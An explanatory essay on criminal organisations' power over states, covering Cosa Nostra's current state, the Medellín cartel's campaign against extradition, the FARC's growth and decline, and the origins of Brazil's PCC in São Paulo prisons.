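Cosa Nostra is much weaker than it was in 1992, but it still extorts money, sells drugs and recruits. In February 2025 police carried out mass arrests in Sicily, mainly to stop bosses from forming a new governing commission, according to the BBC's *Sicily's gangsters complain they can't get the staff*. One boss, Giancarlo Romano, had complained on a wiretap about the quality of new mobsters before a gunman killed him in 2024, but the anti-mafia prosecutor Maurizio de Lucia called Cosa Nostra "alive and present."

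The research group GI-TOC (2025) was less reassured by the same operation. It found that Cosa Nostra could still attract foot soldiers and that members used encrypted phones to coordinate from prison, which undermines the isolation that badly damaged the organization in the 1990s. It also said clans that had fled Sicily after losing earlier wars were regaining strength through partnerships with other mafias. Italy's anti-mafia agency reported in 2025 that Cosa Nostra was forming alliances with the Camorra, the Naples mafia, according to a Reuters article in the South China Morning Post.

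The Mafia's political influence is harder to judge. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues studied Sicilian municipalities from 1992 to 2022 and found that the reassignment of confiscated Mafia property to public uses fell sharply after narrow wins by Forza Italia, Silvio Berlusconi's party, but only in areas with a Mafia presence. Clans can quietly take back unassigned buildings, so the researchers interpret the delay as a reward for votes. The pattern is suggestive, but it does not show that any particular politician made a deal.

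Arrests in 2026 suggest an organisation with deep local roots and modest means. In June, police in Palermo arrested 13 people, including Raffaele Galatolo, a 75-year-old boss who was still managing money and power (Lo Verso, *Palermo, blitz antimafia all'Arenella con 13 arresti*, 2026). In July they detained 15 more in the city's Tommaso Natale district over extortion, weapons and drugs (Italpress, *Blitz antimafia a Palermo, colpo al Clan Tommaso Natale*, 2026). A September operation around Catania and Syracuse led to 25 arrests and the seizure of assets worth about €5.5 million (Distefano, *Vasta operazione antimafia tra Catania e Siracusa, 25 arresti*, 2026). The Palermo bosses whose case reached the Court of Cassation that summer had chosen the singers for a neighbourhood festival (Lo Verso, *Boss e trafficanti*, 2026).

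## The Medellín cartel's war on the Colombian state, 1976 to 1993

Drug traffickers in Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, fought their government and won a constitutional ban on extradition, which they feared more than any other legal measure. Cosa Nostra bombed Italian cities in the same period but failed to overturn the laws it hated.

The cartel's leader, Pablo Escobar, was a minor smuggler in 1976, when police caught him with a small load of cocaine. Lessing (2012) recounts in *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War* that Escobar offered the judges *plata o plomo* ("silver or lead"), a bribe backed by a threat of violence. When the case still looked likely to reach court, he had the arresting officers murdered.

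### How Medellín came to dominate the trade

The Medellín traffickers brought coca paste from Peru and Bolivia, refined it in Colombia and shipped the cocaine north. In the early 1980s, most cocaine bound for the United States passed through the Bahamas. By the end of the decade, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA 2026), the Medellín cartel controlled the trade from processing in Colombia to wholesale distribution in American cities. The Colombian authorities did little to stop its early growth, because many in the elite admired the fortunes the business made, even though they found it unseemly.

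The M-19, a left-wing guerrilla movement, helped turn these separate smugglers into an alliance when it began kidnapping traffickers and their relatives for ransom in the late 1970s. As many as 200 traffickers met in November 1981 and agreed to pay for a private force, *Muerte a Secuestradores* ("Death to Kidnappers"), or MAS. Working covertly with army and police units, MAS tortured and murdered dozens, perhaps hundreds, of M-19 members and associates until the M-19 stopped targeting traffickers. Lessing argues that the traffickers learned to cooperate through this campaign. They divided the American market peacefully for several years, and Escobar, who was good at organising violence, collected money from the others to protect them.

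Estimates of how much cocaine the cartel sold vary widely. When a Miami grand jury indicted Escobar and four other Medellín traffickers in 1986, Time put their share of the world trade at up to 80 percent. The grand jury charged them with smuggling at least 58 tons into the United States since 1978, or about seven tons a year. That must be only what prosecutors could trace, since Colombian police had found 14 tons in a single raid in 1984. For the early 1990s, the DEA estimated that all the Colombian cartels together exported 500 to 800 tons a year.

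The cartel's income is even harder to estimate. At the DEA's mid-1980s street price of about $100 a gram, 58 tons would have sold for more than $5 billion, but the cartel sold wholesale and American dealers kept part of that money. According to LatinNews' *Tracking Trends* (2011), Ricardo Rocha, who wrote a United Nations report on the trade, argued that the cartels' display of riches had led people to exaggerate the trade's economic importance. The cartel still earned enough to pay for a private army and a large network of corrupt officials.

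### Escobar's seat in Congress

Escobar first tried to influence the law through ordinary politics. He paid for football stadiums and built a neighbourhood for people who had been living on a city dump. He also wrote a newspaper column that called for Colombia to revoke its extradition treaty with the United States. In 1982 Jairo Ortega, a candidate for Congress, invited Escobar to run as his alternate. Ortega's movement, New Liberalism, was led by Luis Carlos Galán and Rodrigo Lara Bonilla and had promised to keep "hot money" out of politics. It expelled both men during the campaign, but they joined another Liberal politician and won.

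Escobar's political career lasted little more than a year. President Belisario Betancur appointed Lara Bonilla justice minister, and Lara began investigating drug money in politics and football. Ortega then presented evidence, arranged by Escobar, that Lara himself had accepted a trafficker's donation. Lara publicly denounced Escobar as a trafficker in response, and the newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted an item about Escobar's 1976 arrest. In October 1983 Lara had Escobar expelled from Congress. Escobar later had the newspaper's editor, Guillermo Cano, murdered and its headquarters bombed.

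The following March, police raided Tranquilandia, a complex of jungle laboratories that several traffickers had built together, and made what was then the largest cocaine seizure in the world. On 30 April 1984 Escobar's gunmen killed Lara Bonilla. Extradition was not in effect then, so it probably wasn't the immediate motive. Lessing suggests that Lara Bonilla was killed because he refused bribes and his successor might accept them.

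If so, Escobar badly misjudged the reaction. Betancur had opposed extradition, but at Lara's funeral he announced that he would restore it. He soon signed an order to extradite Carlos Lehder, another leading trafficker. Escobar, Lehder and the three Ochoa brothers, who also led the cartel, fled to Panama for a time.

### The fight over extradition

In Colombia a trafficker could often bribe, threaten or kill the judge. American judges were much harder to corrupt or intimidate, and they could imprison him for life, whereas the longest Colombian sentence was 30 years. Escobar and his partners campaigned against extradition under the name "the Extraditables," with the motto "Better a tomb in Colombia than a jail in the United States." They combined bombings and murders with publicity that portrayed extradition as unpatriotic.

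The legal status of extradition kept changing. In February 1987 police captured Lehder and put him on a plane to Florida within hours. By late June the Supreme Court had struck down the law ratifying the extradition treaty. A year later the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that Colombia's efforts against the drug trade had achieved little. It blamed, among other things, the lack of an enforceable treaty, the violence and the army's reluctance to get involved.

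By 1989 Galán, who supported extradition, had rejoined the Liberal party and was the favourite to win the 1990 presidential election. Gunmen killed him in August during a campaign speech, and President Virgilio Barco declared war on the cartel and restored extradition by decree. Barco's government sent 49 traffickers to the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia Drug Lord Surrenders* (1991).

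Escobar answered with a bombing campaign. Late in 1989 his men bombed the headquarters of the DAS, Colombia's intelligence agency, and blew up an Avianca airliner in flight. The airliner bomb killed 107 people on board and three on the ground. César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as the Liberal candidate, was supposed to be on the plane but was not. Escobar also offered several thousand dollars for every policeman killed in Medellín, and his gunmen murdered hundreds. By 1991 the authorities blamed the cartel for at least 1,000 assassinations (UPI, 1991).

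Others may be responsible for part of that total. Colombian authorities accused Escobar of killing three presidential candidates, but Lessing thinks right-wing paramilitaries probably murdered the two left-wing candidates who died in early 1990. Killing candidates also gave limited control over who took office. Galán's murder kept the favourite out of the presidency, but the job went to Gaviria, whom Escobar had also tried to kill.

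Rafael Pardo, Gaviria's defence minister, disputes that extradition caused the war. He points out that much of the violence occurred between 1986 and 1989, when extradition was not operating, and that governments brought extradition back in response to murders. Lessing replies that Galán's likely victory would have revived extradition. He also thinks Escobar had two purposes, to change the law and to frighten the police and judges who enforced it. This would explain why the killing continued whether or not extradition was in force.

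### The vote of June 1991

The Extraditables declared a truce in July 1990, shortly before Gaviria became president. He said reducing the violence mattered more than ending the drug trade, which he considered a much larger problem and harder to solve. His government promised not to extradite traffickers who surrendered and confessed, and offered shorter sentences to those who also gave up their gains and informed on associates.

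To get better terms, Escobar had a group of journalists and other prominent people kidnapped. They included Diana Turbay, whose father had been president, and an editor of *El Tiempo*, the country's leading daily. Two of the hostages died. The government insisted it wasn't negotiating, but it added legal guarantees for those who surrendered and then agreed that traffickers had to confess to only one crime. The Ochoa brothers surrendered between December 1990 and February 1991. Escobar waited, and freed his last two captives in May 1991.

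On 19 June 1991, the elected assembly writing Colombia's new constitution voted 51 to 13, in a secret ballot, to prohibit the extradition of native-born Colombians. Escobar surrendered a few hours later. Two weeks after that, the cartel announced that it was disbanding its military organisation because of the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Cartel Renounces Terrorism*.

Force was only one reason for the vote. Betancur had opposed extradition before the bombings began, the Supreme Court had rejected the treaty law on procedural grounds, and polls found widespread opposition. Many Colombians thought extradition violated their country's sovereignty. But they also told pollsters that it had caused a surge in terrorism, so the bombs had helped shape public opinion. The US ambassador complained that bribes and intimidation had prevented a free debate. Because the ballot was secret,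 nobody can tell how many delegates voted out of fear, for money or from conviction.

The courts might have ended extradition even without the bombings. But without the violence, it is harder to explain why the assembly put the ban in the constitution, where no president could override it by decree as Barco had overridden the court's ruling. This makes Medellín a strong case of a criminal group changing a state's law by force, even if force was not the only cause.

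The ban on extradition was a limited victory for Escobar. Trafficking remained a crime, Colombian courts could still try people for offences committed abroad, and the government refused him the political amnesty it had given the M-19. The ban also protected his rivals in Cali, who had taken far fewer risks to get it. Congress repealed it in 1997, but only for future crimes. The exemption for past crimes followed months of lobbying, bribery and death threats by traffickers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombia OKs Weak Extradition Law*. It protected the Cali leaders, who were by then in prison, from extradition for their earlier crimes. Colombia later extradited two of them, the brothers Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, on charges of trafficking after the repeal.

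### La Catedral and the hunt for Escobar

Escobar's prison, La Catedral, stood on a hill above Envigado, the Medellín suburb where he was popular. His cell covered about 1,000 square feet, ten times the Colombian standard. The Envigado authorities chose 40 guards to work inside, and the government agreed to keep the army and police beyond the fence. Gaviria called Escobar's surrender a major victory. The magazine *Semana* defended the policy as a realistic admission that the state couldn't catch the biggest traffickers.

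In practice, Escobar ran his business from the prison with little fear of the police or rivals, the DEA notes, and ordered the murder of 22 of his associates. His men killed at least one of them in the prison and buried him in its grounds. When the government tried to move Escobar to a more secure prison in July 1992, he escaped, and prosecutors later charged 28 guards with helping him. The US embassy called the transfer a correct decision carried out with "unbelievable incompetence" and considered corruption the decisive factor, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2008), a research group that obtains declassified records.

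The Search Bloc, a special force commanded by Colonel Hugo Martínez, hunted Escobar for the next 17 months. The United States shared intelligence and flew C-130s carrying surveillance equipment over Colombia. It had already agreed to provide about $504 million in military, police and economic aid for 1990 to 1992, according to the GAO.

The murders at La Catedral had also given Escobar enemies who knew his organisation from the inside. Early in 1993 a group calling itself Los Pepes, "People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar," began attacking his relatives, associates and property. The US embassy first suspected rogue policemen or the followers of two partners Escobar had killed. American analysts later identified Fidel Castaño, a paramilitary leader and former Escobar associate, as the group's chief of operations and reported that the Cali cartel financed it. In March 1993 the security forces killed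 two of Escobar's top lieutenants, and Los Pepes killed two more.

The police and the vigilantes were in contact. According to US intelligence, the head of the national police said in April 1993 that he had told a senior officer to stay in touch with Castaño to gather information. Gaviria ordered this cooperation to stop and told his police intelligence commander to pass the word that Los Pepes must disband. Later that month the group announced that it had disbanded, but the embassy thought it was probably still carrying out attacks in June. Colombia's chief prosecutor had evidence linking key members of the Search Bloc to the group's crimes.

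The extent of American involvement is less clear. The CIA spent most of November 1993 investigating whether US intelligence had reached Los Pepes through the Search Bloc, but its conclusions remain secret. The published documents show that the Search Bloc exchanged information with Castaño, but not how long this went on or whether American officials approved.

On 2 December 1993 the police used radio direction-finding equipment to trace Escobar to a house in Medellín, and shot him and his bodyguard as they fled across the roofs. By then his organisation had lost most of its leaders. Police had killed José Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha in 1989, and the Ochoas were in prison.

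Escobar had gained power by uniting the traffickers against a common enemy, with covert help from the police. Several of those traffickers later joined the police in bringing him down, which the government had made easier by sparing his rivals. Lessing (2017) argues in the chapter *Colombia* that from 1987 the state increasingly concentrated on the Medellín cartel because it attacked officials and the Cali cartel did not.

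### Cocaine after Medellín

Other exporters had begun to replace the Medellín cartel before Escobar died. When he surrendered in 1991, American and Colombian officials believed that Colombia's cocaine output was at a record high and that rival groups already produced more than his. In 1993 the GAO found that Colombia had disrupted many of the cartel's activities, but US officials acknowledged that cocaine was still widely available in the United States.

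The Cali traffickers gained most from Escobar's fall. They posed as businessmen and avoided open war. According to US officials, they gave $6.2 million to Ernesto Samper's successful presidential campaign in 1994. Samper denied wrongdoing. The scandal and American pressure made it hard for his government to leave the cartel alone, and the police began arresting its leaders in 1995.

Some of the men who had hunted Escobar also prospered. Castaño's brother Carlos united Colombia's paramilitary armies, which fought the guerrillas for control of the drug trade. Diego Murillo, known as Don Berna, had belonged to Los Pepes and by the mid-2000s controlled most of Medellín's street gangs. He kept killings low, according to the Cato Institute, and the city's homicide rate doubled after Colombia extradited him in 2008.

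Extradition turned out to be less harsh than the Extraditables' motto suggested. *An Addictive War* (2021), an investigation by the OCCRP network of journalists, examined 37 high-level Colombian and Mexican traffickers and found that at least 23 had spent ten years or less in US custody, many of them after plea deals.

Coca farming moved into Colombia, which by 1999 had become the world's leading grower, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (1999). *Cocaine GDP 2005-2018* (Montenegro, Llano and Ibáñez, 2019) reports that strict eradication cut the planted area from about 163,000 hectares in 2000 to under 50,000 in 2010. By 2017 it had risen to 171,000.

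## The FARC's growth from rural guerrillas to a cocaine-financed army

After the Medellín cartel fell, coca spread through Colombia, much of it in regions where the FARC had more authority than the government. The guerrillas had been in these regions since before the coca arrived. Their movement came out of *La Violencia*, a war between supporters of the Liberal and Conservative parties that killed as many as 200,000 people between 1948 and 1957. Communist peasants took up arms to defend themselves, and some still ran remote valleys after the war ended. Conservative congressmen called these places "independent republics" and demanded that the army retake them.

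In May 1964 the army overran Marquetalia, a communist enclave in the mountains south-west of Bogotá. By the guerrillas' account, it had only 48 defenders. The survivors regrouped with other communist fighters, and in 1966 they took the name FARC. Manuel Marulanda, a peasant who had fought in La Violencia, commanded them, and Jacobo Arenas, a Communist organiser, shaped much of their politics.

For almost two decades the FARC was a small force on the edges of the country, where settlers were clearing forest and rarely saw an official. It ambushed patrols, punished thieves and settled land disputes. None of this endangered the government, which had more reason to worry about urban guerrillas such as the M-19.

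### The plan of 1982

At a conference in 1982, FARC leaders decided to build an army that could attack large bodies of troops. They planned to move closer to medium-sized cities and to areas rich in natural resources, and they sent fighters to Vietnam and the Soviet Union for training. They also added "People's Army" to the group's name.

The FARC also tried legal politics. It agreed to a ceasefire with President Betancur in 1984 and helped to found a party, the Patriotic Union, the following year. Paramilitaries, traffickers and members of the security forces murdered thousands of the party's members, including the left-wing presidential candidate Bernardo Jaramillo in 1990. The FARC had kept recruiting during the ceasefire, so its commitment to peace was doubtful from the start, but the murders gave commanders who preferred war a strong argument. In December 1990 the army captured Casa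 Verde, the group's headquarters since 1965, but the leaders escaped.

| Year | Estimated FARC fighters |
|---|---|
| 1966 | about 350 |
| 1982 | 1,000–3,000 |
| 1990 | 6,000–7,000 |
| 2002 | 16,000–20,000 |
| 2013 | 7,000–10,000 |

These figures are rough. Many come from the Colombian military, and most leave out part-time militias. Even so, they show that the FARC had at least doubled before Colombia became a major coca grower. The coca boom of the 1990s sped up an expansion already under way.

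### How the FARC made money

The early FARC funded itself through contributions, extortion from ranchers and some kidnapping. Settlers in the south began planting coca in the late 1970s. Commanders distrusted the crop at first, but they taxed it rather than banning it because a ban would have lost them the farmers' support.

Coca is easy to tax because of how people process it. *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?* (Angrist and Kugler, 2008) describes how thousands of peasants grew coca on small plots. A few days of simple chemistry turn the leaves into coca paste, which takes up about a hundredth of the volume. Buyers came to collect the paste, so a few armed men at a village market or an airstrip could tax a whole district's harvest. Researchers call such a good a lootable resource because a small group can extract, tax or sell it without large investment.

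The FARC charged coca growers and buyers by weight and collected separate fees for laboratories and airstrips. In return, guerrillas enforced debts and stopped buyers from cheating farmers. During the 1990s, some of its regional units, called fronts, pushed out the independent buyers, bought the coca paste themselves and sold it to traffickers. Some also ran laboratories. In 2006 American prosecutors charged 50 FARC leaders and alleged that the group supplied more than half the world's cocaine. The FARC controlled much of the supply inside Colombia, but others did most of the shipping and selling abroad, so it was less like the Medellín cartel than that figure suggests.

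Kidnapping and extortion brought in much of the rest of the FARC's revenue. Guerrillas stopped cars at roadblocks and held anyone who looked able to pay a ransom. To work out what people could pay, they also carried out what they called an economic census, which Angrist and Kugler compare to a tax return. In 2000 the FARC announced a tax on anyone worth more than $1 million and threatened to kidnap those who refused to pay. Angrist and Kugler cite an estimate by the security analyst Alfredo Rangel that drugs and extortion supplied about 85 percent of the group's revenue. Outsiders could not verify this, but the FARC clearly did not depend on a foreign sponsor, and it survived the Soviet collapse without difficulty.

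The money paid for weapons, food, support for fighters' families and the occasional road, but not wages. Most recruits were young people from the countryside, and many were children.

### Why coca moved to Colombia

Until the early 1990s, Colombian traffickers bought most of their coca paste in Peru and Bolivia, where coca farms were more productive, and flew it home in small planes. Peru's military began attacking these planes and their jungle airstrips in 1992. In late 1993 the United States shifted its antidrug effort from the Caribbean to the Andes, and in 1994 Colombia also began shooting down suspect flights.

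Peruvian growers could no longer reach their main customers and had no export network of their own. An American commander told Congress that the price of coca base, a more refined form of paste, had fallen by half, and by as much as 80 percent in some areas. In Guaviare, in southern Colombia, the price more than doubled between 1992 and 1994. Colombian farmers planted more, and by 1997 the country's potential harvest exceeded Peru's. The campaign against the flights disrupted the route but did not reduce the supply of cocaine, and it moved the crop into territory where the FARC could tax it.

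Angrist and Kugler used this shift to study whether coca causes violence. Comparing places with and without coca would not show this, since farmers may plant it where war has already driven out the police. But the attacks on the flights resulted from decisions about the drug trade and had little to do with how the war was going in any particular part of Colombia. The researchers therefore compared changes in violent deaths among men in 14 departments (Colombia's provinces) that already grew coca in 1994 with changes elsewhere. They left out the departments containing Bogotá, Medellín and Cali, where violence had separate causes.

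Violent death rates in the coca departments and the rest of the country followed similar paths until 1993 and then diverged. Among rural men in the coca departments, the rates were about 36 percent higher in 1995 than expected from the trend elsewhere, and about 49 percent higher in 1997. These figures exclude Meta and Caquetá, which were analyzed separately. In towns, the increases were small and not statistically significant. The rise was also steeper where the FARC had already been active, and it affected men over and under 35 about equally, which suggests war more than fights among young drug dealers.

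Angrist and Kugler found no general rise in earnings in coca regions during the boom, although self-employed people earned perhaps 14 to 34 percent more and teenage boys worked longer hours. They think armed groups may have taken much of farmers' gains from the boom.

The study's estimates are imprecise, and they weaken when the researchers allow each type of department its own long-term trend. The FARC had planned since 1982 to expand, and right-wing paramilitaries were attacking guerrilla areas in the same years, so some of the extra deaths might have occurred without coca. Still, the timing and the difference between town and countryside are hard to explain if coca money had no effect. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found a similar link between oil prices and violence in Colombia.

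### The attacks of 1996 to 1998

In August 1996 several hundred guerrillas overran an army base at Las Delicias, in the southern department of Putumayo. They killed about 30 soldiers and captured 60. In December 1997 they took a mountaintop communications post at Patascoy. The following March they destroyed an elite counter-guerrilla battalion at El Billar, in Caquetá, killing more than 60 soldiers and capturing 43. That August they captured more than a hundred soldiers and police at Miraflores, in Guaviare, days before a new president took office.

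On 1 November 1998, more than a thousand FARC fighters seized Mitú, the capital of the department of Vaupés. The army needed three days to retake the town and had to use an airstrip in Brazil. The guerrillas captured dozens of police, including their commander, Luis Mendieta, whom they held for almost twelve years.

Earlier FARC units had ambushed patrols and attacked small police posts, but the guerrillas could now gather hundreds of fighters in secret, besiege a defended base and carry off prisoners to trade. The army made this easier by scattering small garrisons across the jungle with too few helicopters to rescue them. In 1998 American military analysts feared that the guerrillas could defeat the army within five years. That was probably too pessimistic, since the FARC could not hold even the remote town of Mitú, but it had clearly become more than a problem for the rural police.

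### The demilitarised zone

Andrés Pastrana won the presidency in 1998 by promising peace talks. The FARC demanded that troops first leave five municipalities in Meta and Caquetá, and in November Pastrana withdrew them from an area of 42,000 square kilometres, about the size of Switzerland.

Pastrana had reasons to agree. FARC leaders would not negotiate where the army could seize them, and after Casa Verde and the murders of Patriotic Union members they could point to real dangers. The state had hardly governed the area anyway. The army was also losing battles and needed time to rebuild.

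Critics objected mostly to the terms. Pastrana required no general ceasefire and no independent monitors, and he kept renewing the zone although the talks produced little. The FARC trained recruits there, held hostages, taxed coca and prepared attacks on other regions. The state had given the guerrillas a safe haven and spared them the losses of defending it.

In Angrist and Kugler's figures, violent deaths in Meta and Caquetá peaked in 1998, relative to the rest of the country, and then fell, while deaths from disease rose after the government withdrew. This is weak evidence about the zone itself, because most of the two departments' municipalities lay outside it. But it is consistent with a place where armed men no longer had to fight for control and public services were failing.

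In February 2002 guerrillas hijacked an airliner and kidnapped a senator on board. Pastrana ended the talks, and troops entered the zone's main towns within days. The FARC had therefore held those towns only because the government let it. Its control was firmer in much of the surrounding countryside, which the army could not retake without a greater effort than any government had been willing to make.

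The demilitarized zone probably helped the FARC, but it doesn't explain the group's rise, because the major attacks on army bases came before the zone existed. It also hurt the guerrillas politically. Three years of kidnapping during peace talks convinced many Colombians that negotiation was useless, and in 2002 voters elected Álvaro Uribe, who promised to fight the FARC.

### Plan Colombia and the FARC's decline

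Pastrana had meanwhile negotiated Plan Colombia, an American aid programme. The US Congress approved $1.3 billion for Colombia and its neighbours in 2000, and aid reached roughly $10 billion by 2016. At first the money went mainly to fighting drugs and paid for dozens of helicopters. From 2002, Congress let Colombia use the helicopters against the guerrillas too.

Uribe taxed the wealthy to pay for more soldiers, and during his eight years in office the army and police grew by more than 100,000. The government put police in every municipality, including more than 150 that had none in 2002. Helicopters and night-vision equipment let troops reach a besieged base within hours. A guerrilla column of several hundred was now an easy target for aircraft, so the FARC had to split into groups too small to overrun bases.

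Its leaders were no longer safe either. In March 2008 Colombian aircraft bombed a camp in Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, a member of the seven-man command. A bodyguard murdered another member, Iván Ríos, a few days later, and Marulanda died of natural causes that month. The military killed the field commander Mono Jojoy in 2010 and Marulanda's successor, Alfonso Cano, in 2011. The group replaced each of them and did not split, so killing leaders was not enough to break it.

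Desertion may have hurt the FARC more. The government offered deserters money and legal benefits, and more than 10,000 FARC members took the offer in the decade after 2002. They also brought information about camps and commanders. Army reports of guerrillas killed are much less trustworthy, because soldiers murdered thousands of civilians and presented them as dead fighters. A Colombian court later put the number of victims at 6,402 between 2002 and 2008.

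It is hard to say how much of the decline Plan Colombia caused. Colombia paid for most of the war itself, and eradication had sharply reduced coca planting by 2010. But the helicopters directly addressed the weakness the FARC had exploited at Las Delicias and Mitú.

### The 2016 accord

By 2012 the FARC could not win, but the army had not defeated it, and President Juan Manuel Santos opened talks in Havana. Voters narrowly rejected the first agreement in a referendum. The two sides renegotiated it and signed a new text on 24 November 2016. MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026) reports that more than 13,600 people disarmed. That total is higher than most estimates of the FARC's fighters because it also includes militia members and prisoners.

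The accord promised land to poor farmers and lighter penalties for those who confessed to war crimes. Congress amended the constitution to create a special court and guaranteed the FARC's new party ten seats for two terms. The guerrillas won their largest legal concessions after losing about half their fighters. They had little public support, and their party received less than one percent of the vote in 2018.

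In September 2025 the special court issued its first sentence against the FARC. It gave seven former leaders eight years of reparative work and restrictions on their movements for kidnappings committed between 1993 and 2012. Mendieta, the police commander from Mitú, told Alvarado Ríos and Morón that the sentence was not justice (*Diez años del Acuerdo de Paz con las Farc*, 2026).

In 2017, Colombia recorded its lowest homicide rate in more than three decades. But the state never took over the areas the FARC had left. According to MercoPress, attackers have killed 521 people who signed up to the peace accord, and at the current pace the land reform it promised would take about 400 years. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, calls the accord a mistake. He has cut the special court's budget and broken off talks with the remaining armed groups. Santos blames governments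 for failing to carry out the accord.

### The dissidents in 2026

Some commanders never disarmed. Garrison recounts in *FARC Against FARC* how Iván Mordisco and Gentil Duarte left the peace process to continue trafficking and persuaded others to join what became the Estado Mayor Central (EMC, "Central General Staff"). In 2019 several leaders who had disarmed returned to war as the Segunda Marquetalia, named after the enclave of 1964.

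Both factions have since split. A commander known as Calarcá broke with Mordisco in 2024, and his group has about 2,700 combatants in 111 municipalities, according to *Estado Mayor de Bloques y Frentes (EMBF)*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Another group left the Segunda Marquetalia in November 2024 to keep negotiating, and has 2,000 to 3,000 members, according to the EUAA's *Coordinadora Nacional Ejército Bolivariano (CNEB)*. Several factions have used old FARC bases in Venezuela to escape Colombian troops.

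Alvarado Ríos and Morón put the dissidents' strength at more than 10,000 armed men, which is probably too high. *27.000 combatientes y récord en disputas* (Cajiao, Arias and Tobo, 2026) gives a total of 27,121 members for Colombia's main armed groups at the end of 2025, based on official counts, and only 13,794 of them carried arms. That total includes the National Liberation Army, an older guerrilla group, and the Clan del Golfo, a trafficking organisation with nearly 10,000 members. The official counts may be low, since a researcher told The Bogotá Post that the true number could be 20 or 30 percent higher.

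The armed groups are growing. Cajiao and colleagues found that they gained more than 5,000 members in 2025, partly by offering salaries, bonuses and holidays. By November 2026 the armed forces estimated that the groups had about 29,000 members, up from 13,000 in 2022. The EMC carried out 237 of the 277 explosive drone attacks that the security forces recorded in 2025. In the Micay canyon, a coca region in the south-west, the army holds one town and a few nearby hamlets, while armed groups control the rest. Before voting in 2026, election observers cited by the United Nations (2026) rated 94 municipalities at extreme risk, mainly because of armed groups and the state's weak presence.

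None of the factions has the old FARC's unity or its ability to overrun army bases. Mordisco's and Calarcá's men are fighting each other over illegal businesses in the Amazon region. The fighting killed more than a hundred people in two years, according to *Lo que hay tras la sangrienta guerra entre ‘Mordisco’ y ‘Calarcá’* (El País, 2026). *Gobierno reporta fuerte ofensiva militar contra las disidencias de ‘Mordisco’ y ‘Calarcá’* (Ortiz Anaguano, 2026) reported that the army attacked both groups in August 2026 and killed at least 18 people. In December, dissidents whom the security forces had battered in Antioquia were forming new units to avoid disappearing, according to *Disidencias golpeadas por la Fuerza Pública en Antioquia se están reagrupando* (Giraldo Álvarez, 2026).

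## Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital, from prison gang to transnational power

Unlike the FARC, which grew in regions with few police, the PCC grew among men already in custody in São Paulo's prisons. In October 1992 military police put down a riot at Carandiru, a huge prison in the city of São Paulo, and killed 111 prisoners, most of them defenceless. The state moved some of the survivors to a harsh maximum-security unit at Taubaté, under Carandiru's former warden, and a handful of them founded the PCC there in 1993. The PCC's founding statute, quoted in Lessing and Denyer Willis's *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (2019), called on prisoners to unite so that nobody could massacre them again.

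### What the PCC offered prisoners

The PCC violently eliminated rival gangs, then banned theft, rape, crack use and unauthorised violence in the prisons it controlled. It gave the poorest inmates food, medicine and soap, kept drugs and mobile phones coming in, and bargained with the authorities for better conditions, especially for family and conjugal visits.

The PCC's statute required members outside prison to help those inside with lawyers, money, escapes and support for their families, according to *Criminalidade organizada nas prisões e os ataques do PCC* (Adorno and Salla, 2007). Anyone who prospered after prison and forgot his "brothers" faced death. Adorno and Salla think prisoners submitted to the gang out of fear, calculation and resignation. Prison managers often let its leaders break prison rules for fear that strict discipline would upset a fragile order, and for years state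 officials denied that the PCC existed.

### How imprisonment fed its growth

São Paulo's penitentiaries held 31,842 people in 1994, about two for every employee. By 2006 they held 125,523, about five for every employee. Part of the increase came from moving convicts out of police cells, but the state's total number of prisoners also more than doubled, from 55,021 in 1994 to 138,248 at the end of 2005, according to Pucci. The PCC could often do more than the guards to keep new inmates safe.

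Officials tried to break up the PCC by transferring its leaders to other prisons, where they recruited new members. Lessing and Denyer Willis call this policy disastrous because it helped the PCC take over São Paulo's prison system and set up cells in the rest of Brazil. From 2003, the authorities could also isolate prisoners for 22 hours a day for up to 360 days. Adorno and Salla argue that such treatment deepened the sense of injustice that the PCC drew on. The gang's statute had made closing the Taubaté prison unit a priority.

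Control of the prisons also gave the PCC power over criminals outside them. Skarbek (2011), in *Governance and Prison Gangs*, explains that drug dealers in Los Angeles pay the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, because they expect to end up in jails it controls. Lessing (2017), in *Counterproductive punishment*, describes prison gangs organising street crime in this way from California to Brazil. The more likely a criminal is to go to prison, the more reason he has to obey. Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, report that the PCC charges bank robbers and other thieves a fee that works like insurance. If a court convicts them, they stop paying and the gang protects them in prison.

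A PCC member arrested in São Paulo could therefore keep working for the gang from his cell, and an arrested outsider might join. For the Mexican cartels, an arrest counts as a loss.

The group also became less dependent on its leaders. In 2002 Marco Willians Herbas Camacho, known as Marcola, took over in an internal coup. He replaced the founders' personal rule with fixed posts that members held in rotation, and extended open discussion to every level. One deposed founder later testified that in his day the founders had the last word and everyone else obeyed.

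### The revolts of 2001 and the attacks of 2006

In February 2001 prisoners rebelled in 29 São Paulo prisons at once, coordinating by mobile phone and through secret telephone exchanges. At Carandiru they hung out banners with the PCC's initials.

In May 2006 the PCC also fought outside the prisons, attacking police officers, prison guards, police stations, banks and buses. São Paulo, the largest city in South America, came to a standstill. Adorno and Salla count revolts in 73 prisons during the attacks, Harvard Law School's *Report documents role of state violence and corruption in organized crime* gives 74, and Lessing and Denyer Willis say more than 90.

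Autopsy records show that 439 people died of gunshot wounds in the state between 12 and 20 May. That is far more than in the weeks before or after, but it includes killings unrelated to the PCC. Investigators from Harvard and Justiça Global, a Brazilian human rights group, counted 43 officials among the dead. They also found signs of police execution in 122 killings, 51 of them in supposed shootouts and 71 by death squads. The state's homicide detectives identified the killers in 12 of 14 cases in which officials were killed, but in only 4 of 34 cases in which they suspected police.

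The investigators concluded that the PCC was largely retaliating against corrupt police, who had used wiretaps and kidnapped leaders' relatives to extract bribes. Many accounts instead describe the trigger as the state's transfer of hundreds of suspected members to a remote prison just before the attacks. Both explanations could be true, and both involve the treatment of prisoners and their families, the issue the PCC originally organized around.

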